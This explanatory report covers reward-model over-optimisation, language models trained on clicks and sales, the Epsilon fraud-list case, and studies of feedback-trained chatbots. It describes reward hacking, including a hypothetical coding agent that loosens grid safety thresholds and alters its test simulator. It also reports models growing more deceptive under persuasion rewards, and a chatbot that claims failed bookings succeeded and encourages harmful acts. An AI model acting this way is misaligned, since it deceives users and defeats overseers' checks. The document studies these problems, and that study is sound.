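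Results for high-value customers improved towards the end. In the last four weeks, the firm sent 20% fewer catalogues under the new policy but earned 2% more gross profit before mailing costs. Four weeks is too short to show that the policy would have paid off. The firm was keen to adopt the new policy for its less valuable customers but preferred to keep the old one for its high-value ones.

### Optimising against a reward model

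Most later measurements of over-optimisation build on a study by Gao and colleagues. Because having people judge answers at every stage of optimisation would have been expensive, they used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, trained much smaller reward models on 90% of the labels, and optimised a language model against each small one. Throughout optimisation, they recorded both the small model's score (the proxy) and the gold model's score.

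The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The paper's formulas for gold reward use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and two constants, α and β, that depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation. In these formulas, gold reward is the gain over the starting model. The peaks below follow from the formulas by calculus.

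| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / 4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α / β | exp(α/β) |

For best-of-n selection, α = 1 and β = 0.25 would put the peak at d = 2, with a gold reward of 1. That is a divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gain would disappear at d = 4, a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. A developer who could see the gold reward would have plenty of time to stop, but one who sees only the proxy score cannot tell that the peak has passed.

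The example of noisy candidates partly explains the formulas. The highest of n normal values grows roughly as the square root of ln n, and the divergence of best-of-n selection is roughly ln n. If the errors were independent and normal, gold reward would therefore rise roughly in a straight line as d increased, and β would be zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the comparisons.

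"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives formulas for how the gold reward changes with optimisation, found by trying several and keeping those that fitted best. The best-of-n formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small changes to the model, because it implies an infinite slope at the start.

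Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward curve bent downwards less. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A 6-billion-parameter language model began with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

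One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". When it chose from 100, it picked a remark about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 study showed that more comparisons help but found no clear formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one in the 2026 study that likened reward optimisation to picking from a list. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the largest divergence the developer allows. Their theorem is that the average gain in true reward is at most

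σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the researchers' simplified model, the comparisons contain no information about other answers, so the best guess is that any other answer is average. The developer can do no better than find the best relevant answer among those compared. The best of N normal values is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM. The limit from K depends on how strongly a policy can select good answers while staying within a given divergence.

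More data therefore raises the limit very slowly. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Doubling it from its value at 600 would take about a trillion comparisons. The formula also implies that the allowed divergence from the starting model should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Moving beyond that divergence can't increase the maximum gain and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

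To test the formula, the researchers trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by their much larger gold model. On 128 new prompts, they selected the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the peak gold reward. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, one based on ln M explained 99.0%, and curves based on √M and M explained 80% and 57%. The √(ln M) curve also fitted better than ln M for the two larger models. However, when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest model. The results are strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

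The theorem limits the gain but doesn't predict a fall. The proxy in the researchers' proof is the best possible estimate from the data, so it gives any answer outside the comparisons an average score, and optimisation doesn't favour such an answer over a good one within them. But a trained reward model can give an unfamiliar answer a very high score. The catalogue algorithm had a similar weakness, because it compared estimates without accounting for how many records each was based on.

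### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a language model on comparisons directly, most often by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the earlier result that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. Rearranging this gives

reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability),

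plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The developer puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until its own probabilities predict the raters' choices. The language model then never optimises against a separate reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and two similar methods. The researchers used these methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL penalty. As the models diverged further from their starting point, the share of their summaries that GPT-4 judged better than those in the dataset generally rose and then fell. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning described this pattern well. Models with a weak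 penalty often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. One of the three methods was less prone to over-optimisation, especially with the largest model.

Rafailov and colleagues note that the comparisons cover a tiny part of all possible texts and leave the rest almost unconstrained. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. If the starting model gave A and B equal chances, training on these two judgements requires only that they stay equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time fits the judgements perfectly, but so does one that almost always gives C. In a small artificial task, the researchers confirmed that all three methods can move probability to sequences that do not appear in the data.

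Sparse evidence therefore seems to be the shared cause, whether or not the developer trains a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

In these experiments, over-optimisation led to poor answers and poor summaries. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when it would lead to disaster. They imagine a highly capable agent that knows which outcomes (whole courses of events) it can bring about and chooses the one with the highest proxy reward. The designer has to specify the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible.

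A proxy that gives its highest score to a good outcome isn't enough, because that outcome may turn out to be impossible. The agent then takes the highest-scoring outcome that is possible, so the proxy needs good outcomes near the top for every set of circumstances. If no outcome has more than a probability p of being possible, the designer must prepare for roughly 1/p cases. They prove that the proxy must then contain at least

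D / p

bits of information about what the designer wants. D is large when the required level of safety is far above what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. With a safety level of 0.5 and an arbitrary goal worth about 0.001, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons.

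The weakest point in this argument is its assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Reward models are useful because they can use people's comparisons of some answers to score similar answers. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into clusters whose members are equally good. They argue that the number of cases can remain enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for some tasks, but they do not measure how well real reward models generalise.

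One example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent acting at random would be too incompetent to do this. The designer can usually forbid a particular trick easily after seeing it, but there may be too many possible tricks to forbid in advance.

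They also prove that limited optimisation can be better than none or a great deal, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. As long as some of the initial policies are better than others, there is some proxy and some limit on optimisation that will improve on the starting point, however little information the designer can supply. This resembles the rise and fall of the gold reward in the experiments, but the designer can't work out from the theorem which proxy to use or how much optimisation is safe.

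### The gold reward is also a model

The riddle about holes and water also shows a weakness in the gold reward. The small reward model picked a rambling sentence about potholes from 30,000 answers. The gold model scored this sentence at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not capture any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. The study by Rafailov and colleagues has the same limitation because it uses GPT-4's verdicts.

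This could bias the results in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy both score long answers too highly, for example, optimisation can make answers longer and worse while both scores rise, and the experiment would underestimate the damage. The gold model may also give inaccurate scores to texts unlike its own training data, so part of a fall in gold reward could be measurement error.

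*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a more recent study, has the same difficulty. The researchers trained a gold judge of 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the measure of which story was better. On new pairs, the judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The researchers used it to train smaller judges, then trained story-writing models against those. The gold judge compared the resulting stories, and its choices were used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. In one run, the story-writing model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A model trained for equally long against a judge with no special training ended at 542.

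Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave one immediately. At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the story-writing models trained against them reached a lower peak. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so they can't say that reasoning was the cause. But the result shows that a more accurate score isn't always a better one to optimise, as in the example of rare, very large errors. A developer who tests a judge on human-written stories learns little about how it will rate stories from a language model trained against it.

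The catalogue firm could compare its estimates with actual financial results, though only for six months. A similar test for a chatbot would have to follow what happens to users, which none of these experiments did.

### Two decisions and a vast space of texts

The catalogue policy and the language models failed in similar ways. In both cases, optimisation favoured options with little evidence about them, and the estimated gain was larger than the real one. The new mailing policy sent fewer catalogues to customers whom the firm had almost always mailed, and the language models learned to write texts unlike any that people had compared.

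The researchers could find the weak estimates by counting records, because every mailing policy is a combination of the same 1,000 pairs of a state and a decision, and even the smaller sample had at least 71 records for each pair. A developer can't do this for texts, because nearly every text that a language model could write is absent from the comparisons, and there is no agreed way to divide texts into groups whose members are equally good. The number of possible policies doesn't explain this difference. A firm can only mail or not mail, but making that decision in each of 500 states allows 2⁵⁰⁰ different policies, or about 10¹⁵⁰, which is far more than the 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers in the earlier example of a 100-word text.

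An optimiser can also exploit more error when it has more options to choose from. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the higher of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, and the highest of 10,000 is 3.9 too high. A language model can also keep increasing an overrated feature, such as length, whereas a catalogue firm can go no further once it has stopped mailing a customer.

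## Language models trained to write advertisements that get clicks

A propensity model helps a marketer decide who should receive an existing message, but response data can also guide the writing of new ones. A firm that knows which advertisements people clicked can train a reward model to predict clicks, then train a language model to write texts that score highly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with headlines in *Clickbait?*. They trained a scorer to recognise sensational headlines and found that simply maximising its noisy score produced unnatural phrases. Large advertising companies now use such methods on real customers.

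### How Meta trained AdLlama

Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests variations of their text, which they can use, edit or ignore. Up to five texts can run at once, and Facebook favours the ones that perform best. The original model, released in November 2023, had learned by imitating examples of good rewriting. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a later model, AdLlama, on clicks.

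The data came from advertisers who had written several versions of a text themselves while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. The researchers kept only texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. They paired versions of the same ad and marked the one with the higher click rate (the share of views that led to a click) as preferred. They then fitted a reward model to about 7 million pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, as chatbot developers do with raters' choices. They also trained a model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at telling which of two similar texts would have the higher click rate.

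Such pairs are better evidence of cause and effect than a customer's purchase history, because only the text differs. They still aren't clean experiments, because the tool that ran the versions was also searching for the best one. If Facebook showed two texts to different kinds of people, part of the gap in clicks came from the people rather than the words.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Noise in the data explains some of the errors. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and Facebook shows each one 2,000 times. The better text will have the higher measured rate only about 71% of the time, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong in about 29% of such pairs.

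A weak score can still be useful to a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring texts. If scores and measured click rates were jointly normal, 57% accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22, and the highest-scoring of 100 texts would have a click rate about 0.55 standard deviations above the average.

The researchers next trained the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence − α × length,

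where length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). They added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. If 40 tokens of padding raised the reward by 0.4, as in the earlier example of a padded answer, a penalty of 0.01 per token would cancel the advantage.

The model over-optimised even so. Its reward kept rising, but after a certain number of training steps its texts became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers therefore used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small number of human judgements to choose which version of the model to keep. The second reward model could catch errors peculiar to the first, but the human judges had to catch any errors that both had learned from the same kind of click data.

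### What the ten-week test measured

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives a larger gap, 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the other model. AdLlama very probably increased the click rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

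Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, averaging 19.9 instead of 16.8, without creating more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also gave Facebook more texts to choose from for each advertisement, which could have raised the click rate even if the average text was no better.

In a footnote, the researchers call the click rate a proxy for the true goal, purchases per view. They used clicks because purchases are too rare. In the example above, each text gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 views. If 2% of the people who click buy something, one text leads to 1.2 purchases on average and the other to 1.3, which is too few to tell which text is better.

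This is a good reason to train on clicks, but a weaker reason to judge the result by them, because a test can add up purchases over thousands of advertisers. Jiang and colleagues report clicks, views, advertisements and variations, but no purchases. They describe the higher click rate as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but clicks alone don't show that. If the share of clickers who bought something fell by more than about 6%, the new texts would have led to fewer purchases. A text that makes people curious about a product they don't want could have this effect, while one that explains the product better could increase both clicks and purchases.

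Two features of the system limited the risk of misleading advertisements. Meta trained AdLlama in a single round, on the results of texts written by people, so the model never learned from clicks on its own texts. And an advertiser had to select each text before Facebook would show it. Advertisers know their products and can reject false claims, but they also want clicks, so their approval probably protects customers better against plain errors than against exaggeration. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of generated advertisements back into training so that the model can discover new trends, but this could also teach it new ways to win clicks that don't lead to sales.

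### Learning from its own titles

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Alibaba trained on live results to write product titles for advertisements on a large shopping platform. For each of 200,000 products, a model wrote five titles, each in the style of a different high-quality title. The platform tested these million titles against the existing human-written ones for two weeks, using 5% of its traffic. The researchers paired each winning title with the human-written one it beat, and trained the model on 500,000 such pairs with DPO.

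Chance decides many of these comparisons. In a preliminary study, a model trained on products with 100 page views or fewer predicted the winner of reliable comparisons only 52.3% of the time. A model trained on products with more than 500 views was right 57.6% of the time, close to AdLlama's reward model. The researchers therefore ran two copies of the two-week test in parallel, showing the same titles to separate groups. They gave a pair of titles full weight only if the same title won in both groups, and also gave more weight to larger gains.

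They then compared several methods on a million other products.

| How the model wrote its titles | Products on which it beat the human title | Change in clicks per view |
|---|---|---|
| From a simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating a high-quality title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| After DPO on the live results | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| After DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Across the whole platform, the gain over human titles was smaller, at 1.11%, and revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. If advertisers pay for each click, this revenue rises almost automatically with the click rate, so the increase isn't separate evidence that shoppers bought more.

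The researchers collected feedback from live traffic and then trained the system on it, rather than updating the system after each click. Its advantage over AdLlama is that this feedback covered the kind of text it produces. That reduces the risk of relying on scores for unfamiliar text, but it does not make clicks a better measure of purchases.

### Rewards for purchases and accuracy

The Chinese search company Baidu has tried to narrow that gap by rewarding conversions, in which a person clicks and then does what the advertiser wants. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with rewards for predicted conversions and other qualities. In a live test, actual conversions per view were 9.19% higher than with an older production model. A model trained by imitation had achieved a 5.25% gain.

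The researchers also added the rewards one at a time and recorded the results after 150 training steps. In the table, quality covers whether a text is correct, relevant and free of risky claims.

| Rewards used | Predicted conversions per view | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
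| Quality added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Full system | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

The full system uses the same rewards as the row above it but applies some penalties to the words that caused them. Rewarding conversions made the predicted conversion rate 3.5 times as high, but quality fell by a quarter and the texts became repetitive. The full system restored quality but kept less than a quarter of the predicted gain. The low-quality texts may have been better at winning customers, for example by exaggerating, or the model that predicts conversions may have predicted too high a rate for them. The live test can't show which explanation is right because it included only the full system.

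Another Baidu team checks advertisements against the advertiser's own web page. *Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a description, a second model flags claims that the page doesn't support, and the first model revises the draft. The first model's reward combines this check for unsupported claims with a measure of useful information and a prediction of clicks from a model that Baidu updates every day. Baidu has used the system since late May 2026, and the live test covered more than 140,000 advertisers.

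An automatic judge rated 87% of the finished descriptions faithful to the page, compared with 80% of the drafts just before them and 63% of descriptions written with Alibaba's method. The drafts had slightly higher predicted click rates, and Wei and colleagues explain that early drafts may contain attractive but unsupported claims. In their example, an advertisement for electric pianos promised free shipping until the checker flagged the claim. The revised version still offered a "limited-time discount", although the web page text printed beside it mentions no discount. The judge applied the same criteria as the checker used in training, so the 87% may be too high. However, human graders gave their top grade to a larger share of the new descriptions than of the old ones, by 7 percentage points.

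In the live test, Baidu's advertising revenue rose by 0.74%, and users' lifetime value didn't change significantly. But Baidu chose the kind of description at random for each page of search results, so the same user could see both. A test like this can hardly detect users gradually losing trust in advertisements. Google could measure that loss because it kept users in separate groups.

Newspapers face a similar choice between attention and accuracy. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) use one score to steer a model towards engaging headlines and another to steer it away from clickbait.

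*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial that did measure revenue against a group that saw no sales agent. It tested Javo, a sales chatbot that its developer trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to see either Javo or no chatbot. Revenue per visitor, after refunds, was 10.0% higher with Javo, and customers returned 4.0% of orders instead of 4.1%. Javo's training included examples of respecting a shop's rules and product facts. A version trained without these examples scored slightly higher on a simulated sales test, 7.13 against 7.01, but its success rate on a test of following shop policy was 58% instead of 73%.

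These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and nobody registered the trial in advance or independently reviewed its statistics. Some figures are also odd. Revenue was 16.9% higher with Javo than with a leading general-purpose model in the same chat window, which implies that the general-purpose model reduced revenue by about 6% compared with no chatbot.

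### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested in simulated markets whether training on customers' choices makes a model less honest, which none of these company studies set out to do. El and Zou gave two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama and Qwen, three tasks: writing a sales pitch for an electronic product, a campaign speech based on a candidate's biography, and a social media post about a news article. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

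A third language model simulated an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who read two versions of each text and chose the product, candidate or post they preferred. El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model being trained learns to imitate the version most of the audience chose. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

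Finally, the researchers had a stronger language model check texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Misrepresentation meant conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law, and disinformation meant numbers that weren't in the source. The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem.

| | Llama before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Qwen before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
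|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Populist language (elections) | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |

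The paper's abstract gives relative changes, which sound much larger. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% under text feedback, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The 6.3% comes from rejection fine-tuning, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. It means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of its contests with the original model's, where an even match would be 50%, not that sales rose by 6.3% in the usual sense. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes under text feedback with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism under rejection fine-tuning.

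Most of the changes are also small compared with sampling error. If the texts count as independent samples, the rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about half its standard error. The only changes of two standard errors or more are in social media disinformation, where Qwen's rate rose under both methods and Llama's fell under text feedback. El and Zou report that their results are stable, but they measured spread by repeating the automatic check three times, which doesn't show how much the rates would vary with other products or another training run.

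Problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, and this overall pattern matters more than any single figure. When the researchers replaced the characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The bargain in the title, success at the cost of honesty, doesn't fit every case. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, yet its pitches won only 50.1% of contests.

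El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result. The 925 answers came from 38 people judging 49 products, so they provide less information than 925 independent choices would. Still, training on feedback from invented characters seems to have made the pitches more appealing to real readers. The participants had no product to inspect and weren't spending money, so false claims carried no penalty. El and Zou point out that real users might penalise fabricated claims, which could reduce the problem.

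### Persuasion and accuracy in other experiments

In a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate. This supports the general concern with evidence from real people rather than a simulated audience, although political arguments may differ from sales pitches, which customers can compare with the product.

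Experiments on bargaining and on conflicting incentives give mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models trained only to get good deals became more deceptive, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The deception was in their offers, while their language stayed bland. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in how often a model deceived people after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which may be too little training to reveal the effect. Together with Baidu's results, these experiments suggest that accuracy often suffers when the reward ignores it, but they don't support a fixed ratio between sales gained and honesty lost.

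### Choosing the reader and writing the message

When a model only chooses recipients, someone at the firm can read the letter and know what every customer will be told, but a model that writes the messages can produce more texts than anyone will read. Advertisers in the AdLlama test created about 640,000 variations. If the share of misleading texts among them rose by 0.32 percentage points, as it did for Llama's sales pitches, about 2,000 more advertisements would be misleading. A manager who read a hundred of the variations would probably not notice the increase.

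The costs also fall on different people. A firm that mails the wrong customer pays for the wasted letter, so it has a reason to improve its model. If a false claim persuades someone to buy, the customer bears the cost first, and the firm's response rate goes up. The firm suffers only if customers return the product, complain or stop buying, and a click rate doesn't measure any of these.

A firm can randomly assign texts to customers, which it can't do with purchase histories, and so learn which text causes more responses. This test only compares the texts with each other, so the firm still needs a hold-out group that receives no message to learn whether either text was worth sending.

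A new text also makes the old propensity model less reliable, because that model learned who responds to the old text. A firm that wants to choose both the message and its recipients has to estimate how each kind of customer responds to each kind of message. With 500 groups of customers and 20 messages, it has to estimate 10,000 response rates instead of 500, each from a twentieth of the data if it divides its customers evenly among the messages. The resulting model can find the customers for whom a message is most useful, but if it learns only from responses, it will also match misleading claims with the people most likely to believe them.

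## Finding the people most easily influenced

Some people respond to an offer because they want what it promises and have judged that it is worth the price. Others respond because they can't judge it, perhaps because they are ill, lonely or desperate for money. A propensity model gives both groups high scores. If the offer is bad, most people who can judge it will throw it away, so many of those who respond will be people who can't. Maximising response can then concentrate the harm on a few people, even if nobody built the model to find them.

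### How a bad offer finds its victims

Suppose a fraudster writes to 100,000 people, telling them they have won a large prize and can claim it for a $20 fee. 2,000 of them have trouble judging such letters, and 20% of this group pay. Only 0.5% of the other 98,000 pay. Each letter costs $0.50 and there is no prize to buy, so the break-even response rate is 0.50/20 = 2.5%.

| | Mail everyone | Mail only the 2,000 |
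|---|---|---|
| People who pay | 890 | 400 |
| Response rate | 0.89% | 20% |
| Fees received | $17,800 | $8,000 |
| Cost of letters | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Result | −$32,200 | +$7,000 |

The fraud loses money unless someone can find the 2,000, so a company that sells the right list makes it viable. The 2,000 are 2% of the population but 45% of those who pay, so a model fitted to a test mailing will pick up whatever distinguishes them in the records, such as earlier payments to similar schemes, without needing data on age or illness.

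Better marketing measures wouldn't protect these people. Almost none of them would have sent $20 to a stranger without the letter, so an uplift model would class them as persuadables and put them at the top of the list. A lifetime value model would favour those who pay repeatedly. Both measures bring the proxy closer to the sender's goal, which here is to get the victims' money.

### Epsilon's "opportunity seekers"

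Epsilon Data Management, one of the largest marketing companies in the world, sold lists to schemes of this kind from 2008 to 2017. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $150 million to resolve a charge of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. Epsilon admitted the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). The company had about 2,000 clients at any one time. Its models combined a client's sales records with those of other clients to identify people likely to respond to that client's mailings.

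A unit that brought in about 1% of Epsilon's revenue served firms that sold by post. Its staff supplied data to dozens of clients they knew to be frauds. Some of these clients sent letters announcing a prize that the recipient could collect for a small fee, and others sent letters from a supposed psychic who claimed to have had a vision about the recipient. The unit sold data on more than 30 million Americans to fraudulent schemes.

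According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) of two Epsilon employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, clients generally had to share information about their existing customers as well as pay. To build a client's list, Epsilon mainly used data from other clients in the same industry. A seller of garden tools would get a list of people who resembled other garden suppliers' customers, while a prize scheme got a list of people who resembled other prize schemes' victims.

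The charges include four cheques from a victim identified as R.H., for $20, $30, $20 and $20, posted within about five weeks in August and September 2016. Each cheque made R.H. a better prospect for the next letter, by the usual measures of recency, frequency and monetary value.

The lists also drew on data from legitimate businesses and charities, including some with many elderly customers or members. Epsilon used data from its fraudulent clients to improve its models for legitimate ones. To find the people its staff called "opportunity seekers", Epsilon only had to look for those likely to respond, and it admitted that these people were frequently elderly and vulnerable.

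The harm was concentrated even among the victims. According to the Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*, one client bought nearly 100 lists and used them to defraud more than 218,000 people of over $23.7 million, an average of about $109 each. More than 12,000 of them lost money to the scheme over 20 times. If each payment was $20, like most of the cheques in the indictment, this group paid at least $5 million, which means about 5.5% of the victims supplied at least a fifth of the money.

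### What the staff knew

Epsilon's staff saw sample letters, and a letter telling thousands of people that each has won millions of dollars can't be true. Epsilon admitted that it kept one astrology client from 2008 until November 2014, when a federal court ordered the client to stop committing mail fraud. A manager then wrote that the client had brought in revenue for five years before "the law caught up with them". About a year later, after the fraud had closed, an employee offered a prospective client a model built on the scheme's list of victims.

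Another client joined in April 2017. It used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox, and had registered its name within the previous sixty days, yet claimed 178,000 customers. An employee wrote to the unit's manager, "We have to be careful, but I think they will mail aggressively." His precaution was to limit how much the client could owe Epsilon. The unit sold this client 5,000 names in May and 24,000 more in late July.

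The indictment also alleged that a colleague raised concerns with Reger about the astrology letters in about 2010, and that Reger replied that someone else would take over the account if the colleague dropped it. Both defendants' pay depended partly on the unit's data sales.

Epsilon's $150 million included $127.5 million for victims and a $22.5 million penalty. The penalty range under the sentencing guidelines was $30 million to $60 million, but the government accepted less because the company had cooperated. Epsilon closed the unit and promised to vet its clients and review the letters they planned to send. According to the Department of Justice, the compensation scheme had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people by September 2024.

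The NonProfit Times' *Ex-Epsilon Executives Found Guilty In Fraud Case* reports that a former vice president, Steven Fritz Kessler, pleaded guilty in 2018. A jury later convicted Reger and Lytle, and in September 2024 a judge sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four. *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* (Konieczny, 2026) reports that in January 2026 both men asked a federal appeals court to overturn their convictions.

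KBM Group, another data company, was also involved in such sales. In June 2021 it agreed to pay $42 million in a similar settlement, subject to court approval, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recognizes World Elder Abuse Awareness Day*.

These cases show that an ordinary response model, used in the ordinary way, is good at finding victims. They don't show a model harming people without its owner's knowledge, because the people who sold the lists knew what their clients were doing.

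### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

An early experiment tested whether a chatbot could learn to find such people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and some safety training. They trained it in repeated rounds:

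1. The current model talked with simulated users, played by other language models.
2. The simulated users rated its answers.
3. The researchers took the conversations with especially high and especially low ratings, and trained the model to make the first kind more likely and the second less likely.
4. The updated model held the conversations for the next round.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation. A company that runs a chatbot can collect these from its users for free, whereas comparisons between two answers usually require paid raters. Because each round rates the model's latest behaviour, the model can develop tactics that were not in any earlier data.

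The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
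| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

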